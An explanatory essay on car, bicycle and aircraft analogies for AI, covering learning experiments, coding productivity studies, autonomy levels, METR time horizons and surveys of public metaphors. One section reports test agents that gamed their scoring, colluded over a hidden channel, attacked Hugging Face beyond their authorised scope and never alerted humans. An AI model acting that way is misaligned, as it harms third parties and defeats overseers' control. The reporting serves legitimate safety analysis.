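A school experiment came close to testing Brake's distinction between throttle and pedal assist. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in three groups. One group had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface. Another had GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes. The four 90-minute sessions took place in autumn 2023 and covered about 15 per cent of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

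In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), students did better during practice when they had AI. After the researchers took it away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI. The researchers think these students had used it as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented the loss.

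GPT Base was a forklift in Chiang's sense. GPT Tutor fits the pedal-assist comparison less well. A rider with pedal assist still gets some exercise and can attempt steeper hills, so one might expect the tutor's students to have overtaken the control group, but they only avoided most of the loss. Both programs used GPT-4, so the difference between them came from product design, and no single vehicle can describe the model itself.

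Adults learning at work might be more careful, since they may need the skill later. Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. All of them regularly used the language Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

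The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin give it as 17 per cent). They weren't significantly faster. A summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives average times of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors during the tasks and fixed them alone.

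Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked only for code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
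| Asked for code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in the last three rows scored about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. The same assistant acted like a forklift for some users and more like pedal assist for others. But people chose how to use it, and the kind of person who asks for explanations may learn more anyway. The groups, of two to seven people, are also too small to rank the six approaches.

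The results suggest that people who let AI write their code can still learn, as long as they then work out what the code does. Brake's advice assumes that people will make this effort when they don't have to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent did so in the next pilot despite a stricter warning. A tutor that only gives hints won't help much if the student has an ordinary chatbot open in another window.

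The paper does not show that AI makes its users slower or dumber, although people treated it as proof of both, as Sean Goedecke observes in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. The difference in time could easily be due to chance, and the quiz tested what people knew about one package shortly after they first used it. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to study.

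In both experiments, people failed to gain a skill, as the forklift comparison predicts. Neither experiment tested whether people lose a skill they already have, which is what Fourrier's comparison with driving predicts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that long reliance on AI can erode programmers' ability to check its output, but describes the evidence in this area as mostly qualitative or from other fields. A good test of skill loss would follow experienced people for a year or more and regularly have them work without AI.

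### Whether users go faster

The bicycle, e-bike and car comparisons all imply that AI makes its users faster. Early trials found that people completed short, isolated programming tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI. But a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower with it. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because it came before the models of late 2025 and early 2026, which many programmers considered a big advance.

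He and colleagues studied a software company over a period that includes those models. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, as measured by pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues review before accepting it. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The pull requests also got larger, so developers hadn't reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

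AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use in April 2026. Two other statistical methods gave average gains since adoption of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

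Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and most of the further gain came with continued use. This fits Willison's remark that people have to learn to ride an e-bike, although He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of improvements in the models. The AI also became more expensive to use, as if the e-bike's motor needed more and more power. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from 42 to 856 dollars per developer, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

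Pull requests are only a step towards software that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also looked at the later steps. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the factor by which each kind of output increased among developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

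| Output | Multiplied by |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and launching products. In their model, each step combines the output of the step before with human effort, and a number called the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made here to keep the example simple, the model gives

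output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With code and effort both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and ten times as much code raises it to just under 1.26. No amount of code can raise output above 1.26 unless people also put in more effort. In the same way, a faster car doesn't help a driver who has to wait for a ferry.

The extra releases also did not lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues checked four marketplaces for apps and other software and found more new apps in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

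S. S. Wilson could put a salmon and a jet on the same chart because a kilometre is the same distance for both, but programming has no such common unit. Developers with AI produced 17.3 times as much by one measure and 1.3 times as much by another, so anyone who claims that AI makes people a certain number of times faster has to specify what they count as output.

### Bystanders and roads

Code reviewers are in much the same position as Greg Wilson's pedestrians. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviews filled much of the gap. Some of the time that programmers saved therefore meant more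 work for their colleagues or fewer checks by people.

Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses code that fails in use or will be hard to maintain.

The effect may also be smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it.

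Data from the company He and colleagues studied modestly support Fourrier's point about rushing. Developers there went from 14.1 to 15.2 active days a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output, so most of the gain came from doing more in the time they already worked.

The company's results also suggest that code might be to AI what roads are to cars. Using AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 and by an estimated 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller figure could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. If other companies see the same difference, they will have a reason to rebuild old software to suit AI, much as planners rebuilt cities to suit cars.

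Such changes can begin with a harmless vehicle. S. S. Wilson called the bicycle "the most benevolent of machines", but he also recounts how cyclists in Britain and the United States campaigned in the late nineteenth century for better roads, which cars then used. Fourrier's broader claim that people now find it harder to explore the web on foot is plausible, but she supports it with observations, not measurements.

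### The wrong hill

One of Brake's readers objected that an e-bike doesn't get anyone up the wrong hill. All the vehicle comparisons have this weakness. A bicycle goes where its rider steers, and at the top she can see where she is. A language model may solve a different problem from the one its user had in mind, or report that it has fixed a program that still doesn't work. Fourrier comes close to admitting this when she writes that a badly steered model will "drive you into a ditch with perfect confidence". An ordinary car can end up in a ditch, but it doesn't then announce that it has arrived. (Cars and aircraft that partly steer themselves are a better match here.)

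A user often hasn't fully chosen the destination either. Chiang (2024) argues in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* that novelists and painters make choices that are alien to AI. Practical work also involves many choices. Someone who asks an agent for a login page may not have considered how many wrong passwords it should allow, or what should happen when a customer has lost her phone. The agent's page will do something in each case, and the user may not learn what until a customer complains.

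For this reason, losing skill by relying on a language model matters more than losing fitness by relying on a car. An unfit driver can still read road signs and notice a wrong turn. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers with AI fell furthest behind those without it on finding errors, the skill they would need to notice the assistant's mistakes.

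## Aircraft and self-driving comparisons: how it works and who is in control

Besides describing a model's effects on its user, writers use comparisons with vehicles to show how loosely people use the term "AI", to argue that a machine can think without working like a brain, and to ask who is in control when an agent acts alone. The question of control became urgent in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

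### One word for every vehicle

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a world where the only word for cars, buses, bicycles and spacecraft is "vehicle". People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bicycles and the other trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, journalists report that vehicles have got faster, so people ring their dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive. Fraudsters do well because buyers don't know which claims to believe.

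The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who talk about "AI" are in much the same position. They want readers to separate generative AI, such as chatbots, from predictive AI, which claims to forecast what will happen to a person. In one of their cases, a program predicted that an 85-year-old American patient would be ready to leave care in 17 days. After 17 days she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker, but her insurance payments stopped anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI has made real progress, but say predictive AI often doesn't work at all. Because both are called "AI", someone impressed by ChatGPT may trust a program for choosing job applicants that has little else in common with it.

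Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who used the comparison in a 2025 report on the future of AI research. Brooks added skateboards, nuclear submarines and container ships to the list, and concluded that almost anything said about "vehicles" would be true of only a small fraction of them. The Language Log author used to explain that "AI" now means something like "complicated computer program", but finds the vehicle comparison clearer.

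In *Auto Intelligence*, the blogger dhealy takes the idea further and assigns a vehicle to each kind of AI. Netflix's film recommendation systems are trains, small models on a phone are bicycles, and ChatGPT is Uber, because its customers pay for access to a machine they don't own. The list shows how much "AI" covers, but it mixes categories, since the trains and bicycles represent types of software and Uber represents a way of selling it.

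The thought experiment works less well within a single language model. A bicycle can't turn into a truck, but the same model can translate a letter and then run as an agent once someone connects it to tools.

### Planes, birds and submarines

People often answer the claim that language models can't think because they work nothing like a brain by pointing out that planes fly without flapping their wings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make this argument in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, noting that engineers succeeded at flight once they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics, and that nobody tests a plane by whether it can fool pigeons. Karpathy suggests in his essay on ghosts that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds. He told Patel that he takes a practical view of this because he wants to build useful things, not animals.

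The aircraft comparison shows that a different mechanism can reach the same result, so a difference in mechanism alone doesn't prove a difference in ability. But it isn't evidence that a particular machine has reached that result, since many early fixed-wing machines never flew.

Planes and birds are also easier to compare than models and brains, because the same physics applies to both:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

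The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In round figures, a 350-gram pigeon gliding at 15 metres per second on 0.06 square metres of wing needs a coefficient of about 0.4 to stay up. So does an 1,100-kilogram light aircraft flying at 55 metres per second on 16 square metres of wing. An engineer can therefore say exactly what the two have in common and show that they need wings but not feathers to fly. Nobody has a comparable equation for thinking. When a critic points out that a language model has no body or no goals of its own, we can't yet tell whether thinking requires these, as flight requires wings, or whether they are optional, like feathers.

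The comparison also depends on the result being as easy to check as flight, which anyone can see. We say that a plane does what a bird does, even though it can't land on a twig, find its own food or raise young, only because people cared about travelling through the air. With a language model, people often disagree about which result matters. The comparison suits a mathematical proof better than legal advice or teaching, where the quality of an answer depends on what later happens to the client or pupil.

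The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made another version of the argument in a keynote address, *The threats to computing science* (Dijkstra, 1984). He said that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. The answer for submarines depends on how English speakers use the verb "swim" (Russian speakers use the same verb for ships and swimmers), and it doesn't affect how deep a submarine can dive.

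Dijkstra's complaint was that Alan Turing, who had proposed criteria for machine thought, and John von Neumann, who had compared computers with brains, had confused the young field about its subject. He called von Neumann's analogies wild enough for a medieval thinker. He wanted computer scientists to work out which mechanisms they could describe clearly, without getting lost in complexity of their own making. People often quote his remark for a different purpose, to support judging machines purely by what they do.

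Later in the address he attacked the belief that machines do everything better and more cheaply than people. In June he had tried to order a telephone for September, and learned that the computer would drop his order after 30 days. The system may well have handled ordinary orders quickly, but how its results compare with those of a clerk with a notebook depends on whether one counts orders processed or customers served.

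### Driving levels and copilots

The engineering association SAE International publishes a standard, J3016, that sorts cars by how the driving is divided between machine and person:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At most gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road throughout |
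| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the car signals |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions, and can stop safely without help | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3, when the person no longer has to watch the road. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, cites the standard as an example of how such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. Such scales are older than self-driving cars, and began with a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines by remote control.

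The same scheme takes its levels for agents from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same agent and the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

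| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does some tasks, takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent, asks for changes |
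| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or permission | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the activity log or switches the agent off |

Feng and colleagues think the name "copilot", which Microsoft and others use for AI products, suits level 1 tools, because they stay in the background until the user calls on them. But an airliner's copilot is a trained pilot who checks the captain's decisions and can land the plane if the captain falls ill. Users who take the name literally may expect the software to catch their mistakes without being asked.

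Product names are also a poor guide to how much a product does alone. GitHub Copilot began in 2021 by completing lines of code, and GitHub now also uses the name for an agent that takes a job and returns a finished set of changes. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's agent Operator at level 2 in their scheme, which uses "operator" for the user's role at level 1.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step, or let a simple agent that can only use a calculator run all day unsupervised. The driving levels can give the opposite impression, that a higher level means a better machine and that progress means reaching level 5.

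Driving is a single task, so a manufacturer can list the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as a dry motorway in daylight. Such a list is much harder to write for an agent that could be given almost any task. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's level of autonomy for a particular set of tools and a particular environment. Adding even one tool could mean renewing the certificate. To find the right level, an assessor would first run the agent without help, then gradually add human involvement until it succeeded often enough.

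Human attention may be a weak point regardless of what the certificate allows. Feng and colleagues worry that people at level 4 will approve requests without reading them, much as a driver using level 2 automation may stop watching the road after the car has driven well for an hour.

### How far an agent can go alone

The levels describe who supervises an agent but not how long a task it can finish. METR measures this with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Because the horizon is based on how long people take, a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish or fail a 16-hour task in minutes.

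METR times experts on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same ones, and fits a curve to the results. We can write the curve as

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 0.9 (invented values). The model then still fails about one in 13 tasks that take a person an hour, and it reaches an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks shorter than about three and a half hours. Nobody would hire a driver who completed half her journeys, so the 50 per cent figure is better for comparing models than for deciding what to leave them to do alone.

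In 2025 the horizon of leading models was around 110 minutes and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the horizon would reach about ten working weeks.

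Such figures should be treated as approximate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) was using in January took a person eight hours or more, and by September METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates of how long people take are also uncertain. In March, METR estimated that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60 per cent. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks.

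The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Most of METR's tasks involve software and research. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer, partly because the models process images poorly. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Models also did worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success on these tasks is least like getting a plane off the ground, because an expert has to decide what counts as good.

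Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark the answers, while real work is messier. He cites figures from inside OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied. Similarly, a self-driving car's rapid improvement on a test track isn't enough to predict when it will cope with roadworks in a city.

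### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did and why. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

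OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work in isolation and obtain a hidden piece of text by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

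Most of the agents were looking for information about how OpenAI would score the test. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned this in their reasoning, 89 mentioned task solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. It didn't, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

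These counts are provisional. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

The incident is a poor match for a self-driving car crash. A car that crashes has usually failed to detect something or misjudged what it detected, so better perception would prevent many crashes. It would not have prevented this incident, because the agents' reasoning often recorded that they were breaking the rules. One agent noted that its user had authorised work on the target server and not on Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then went ahead because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. One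 refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access. In most cases, though, an ethical objection in an agent's reasoning made little difference to what it did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

The driving levels also assume one car and one person, whereas the agents at OpenAI gave each other work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents ruined their own chances in the test to run experiments for the group. Feng and colleagues' scheme fits this case a little better because it allows an agent's user to be another agent. But it places one user above each agent, and these agents had conflicting instructions from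 OpenAI and the message board. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed the others, though Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this.

Farrell and his colleagues compare large models to a bureaucracy, and in some ways the agents were more like one than like a car. They divided up the work, passed on orders and left nobody clearly responsible. When Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts, they found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. In one case, the agent reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed passwords.

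Feng and colleagues thought that level 5, where the user has only an off-switch, might be justified in a closed environment that couldn't affect the outside world. OpenAI's test was supposed to be such an environment. Someone also has to notice when to use the off-switch. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

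The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something external stopped them, but don't know what, so it's unclear whether anyone meant to stop the attack. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Brakes, pace and race

By autumn 2026, people were applying the language of driving to the whole industry. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". On 5 November METR reported on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. In its headline for the story, the Argentine news site Infobae wrote that Anthropic had not put the brakes on AI and that its models were now advancing twice as fast as before.

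Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress is close to double its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers that share very uncertain. On those figures, progress without that use of AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate. An ordinary car doesn't improve its own engine, so people who picture AI as one may underestimate the consequences of waiting.

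Amodei wants the industry to slow its pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is willing to consider a full stop. He writes that a simple extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn, less than a year away. If it happens that quickly, he writes, it is likely to kill everyone, although it might go well.

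Opponents commonly reply that AI development is a race, so a company or country that slows down alone will only let a less careful rival take the lead. Others doubt that AI is improving so fast. Naam's figures support this doubt, and METR warns that its estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. dhealy takes a milder position based on the history of the car, and expects people to add controls as they adopt AI, as Americans did with driving licences and compulsory insurance. But dhealy also notes that cars still kill more than 40,000 Americans a year, and that nobody would call AI a success if it killed as many.

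Nobody has agreed on a finishing line for AI development, and several companies can profit from similar models, so it lacks the shared finish and single winner that "race" implies. The word can still change how companies behave. Anthropic left most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the published report, on the grounds that it might speed up other AI developers. This made it harder for the public to check how fast Anthropic was progressing.

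"Pace" sounds more cooperative, since runners can agree on one, but it implies that everyone should keep going in the same direction. That suits Amodei, whose company builds these models. The word leaves out people who want to stop or want a different kind of AI.

AI has no single speed that a brake could reduce. Models have advanced quickly in coding and much less in judgement or in using a screen. A government could limit the largest training runs, delay releases or forbid unattended agents in hospitals, and each measure would slow something different. In this debate, "brakes" can mean deliberate measures like these or obstacles that nobody chooses. Infobae uses the word for shortages of ideas, computing power or data when it writes that METR found no major brakes on progress over the next 12 months.

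The pedal analogy also requires a driver. Mowshowitz writes that "we could stop the labs" and then that the labs could choose to stop, which would make two different groups the driver. A company can slow only its own work, while a government can stop companies within its borders. Slowing the whole field would take an agreement, which is more like an enforced speed limit than a brake pedal.

Even a company that does stop may gain little. OpenAI paused some evaluations after its agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July. It fixed the weakness it had found and replaced the affected system, and the replacement erased the messages agents had left there. It allowed testing to restart on 7 July. Within a day the new agents had found another way to communicate, and four days after the restart hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.

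## What experiments and surveys show about the effect of analogies

People who call AI development a race, or a chatbot a parrot, usually expect the comparison to influence their listeners. Surveys can show which comparisons people use, but only an experiment can show that a comparison changed anyone's mind. People who change their minds may still use chatbots as before, so researchers have to measure behaviour separately.

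### What people compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked people to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like" and to give a reason. The samples matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. After the researchers removed answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, 11,790 remained. They used software to group answers with similar meanings, then merged the results into 20 groups, which covered nine answers in ten. The table shows some of these groups.

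| AI is like | Share of answers | Change over the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool, such as a calculator | 10% | No clear change |
| A brain | 10% | No clear change |
| A search engine | 9% | Fell |
| An assistant | 8% | Rose |
| A robot | 8% | Rose |
| A computer | 7% | Fell |
| A mirror | 4% | Fell |
| A child | 4% | Rose |
| A teacher | 3% | Rose |
| A friend | 2% | Rose |
| A god | 1% | Rose |
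| A thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

The analogies that specialists argue about hardly appear in the answers. None of the 20 groups is for parrots, predictive text or compressed files, although groups such as "mirror" and "animal" may include a few such answers. One person compared AI to a ghost, but only because it is there, can help you and might not be good.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like each comparison was. They used a language model that fills in missing words, and checked whether it expected "he" or "she" in place of "AI", or "it":

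score = ln( p(he or she) / p(it) )

Suppose the model assigns these invented probabilities to the blank in "___ is a teacher": 0.06 for "he" or "she" and 0.02 for "it". The score is the natural log of their ratio, ln 3, or about 1.1, and any score above 0 counts as human-like. Human-like comparisons became 34 per cent more common over the period. A similar score for warmth rose by 41 per cent, while one for competence fell by 8 per cent.

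The warmth and competence scores are crude. They depend on how close an answer is to lists of words that people associate with warmth or ability, and "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" both score as warm. Averages over thousands of answers are more reliable, but not enough to justify much confidence in the exact percentages.

People whose comparisons were warm or suggested competence trusted AI more. Age, gender, ethnicity and how often people used AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust, and adding the comparisons and their scores raised this to 21 per cent. The comparisons may not have caused the trust, because someone who already likes a chatbot may be more likely to call it a friend. More human-like comparisons didn't always accompany higher trust, since women used more of them than men but trusted AI less.

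The last answers date from August 2024, when few people had used an agent, so the list may look different today.

Where people get their comparisons is harder to establish. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models and health, published between December 2022 and December 2024. These rarely explained that a language model generates new text instead of finding existing text. Someone who learned about chatbots from such material could reasonably conclude that chatbots work like search engines.

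### Folk theories

A folk theory is an informal explanation that people use to make sense of a technology and decide what to do with it. Experts can hold one alongside their technical knowledge. According to Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, phrases such as "stochastic parrot" and "blurry JPEG" began as limited comparisons and became folk theories when people reused them as complete accounts. Lin sorts the resulting mistakes into six:

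| Misconception | What is true in it | What it overlooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model is just autocomplete or a parrot | Pretraining consists of predicting the next token | Later training, tools and the rest of the product |
| It gives the average of the internet | Pretraining teaches it which continuations are likely | Prompts and sampling settings affect which ones appear |
| It only repeats its training text | It can reproduce some passages word for word | It also recombines what it has learned |
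| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights are fixed and the context window is limited | The product may store notes and logs separately |
| Safety training is a filter that can be taken off | Some products do have separate filters | Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | It can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Doing a task well is different from having beliefs or aims |

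The second misconception makes bland output seem inevitable, but it is partly a choice, because developers set the temperature.

Lin compiled the list from published debates and earlier research, not from a survey, so it doesn't show how many people hold each belief. But some of the mistakes appear in official rules. Lin notes that, as of April 2026, the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science told authors that generative AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin would rather these organisations asked which task an author had used AI for, and how reliable it is at that task. This advice would also stay accurate for longer, since a blanket statement about what AI can't do may be wrong within a year.

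### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists were already arguing about whether metaphors change opinions before chatbots became popular. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city, and the other as a virus infecting the city. People who read the beast version were more likely to favour policing and punishment, while those who read the virus version were more likely to favour social reform. Cheng and colleagues cite this line of research as evidence that metaphors can change people's behaviour without their noticing.

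Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to repeat the result in 2014. They ran four experiments, adding a version of the report with no metaphor and, in two of the experiments, asking for people's opinions before they read the report. They found no difference between the effects of the beast and virus metaphors. Reading about crime made people more supportive of enforcement whichever version they read.

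The disagreement shows that an experiment on AI metaphors needs a neutral group or a measurement taken beforehand. Without one, researchers can't separate the effect of a metaphor from the effect of spending ten minutes thinking about the subject. The disagreement also suggests that a metaphor's influence, if any, may depend on details of the text and the audience.

### Machines, tools and companions

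*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2024 experiment that compared three ways of presenting language models to 470 Americans with no special knowledge of AI. One group watched a video that presented models as machines and explained how they generate text. A second group watched a video that presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and a third watched one that presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Each video lasted under five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. A fourth group watched no video.

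Everyone then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Companion video | The other three groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that includes having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The result held when Chen and colleagues left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, and again in August 2025 with 604 new people. The emotional rating was still only 2.15, close to the bottom of the scale, so hardly anyone came away thinking that chatbots have rich emotional lives.

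In this experiment, a short message could increase how much mind people saw in a model, but the machine and tool videos did not measurably lower these ratings compared with watching no video. The emotional ratings were already low, but the cognitive ones had plenty of room to fall.

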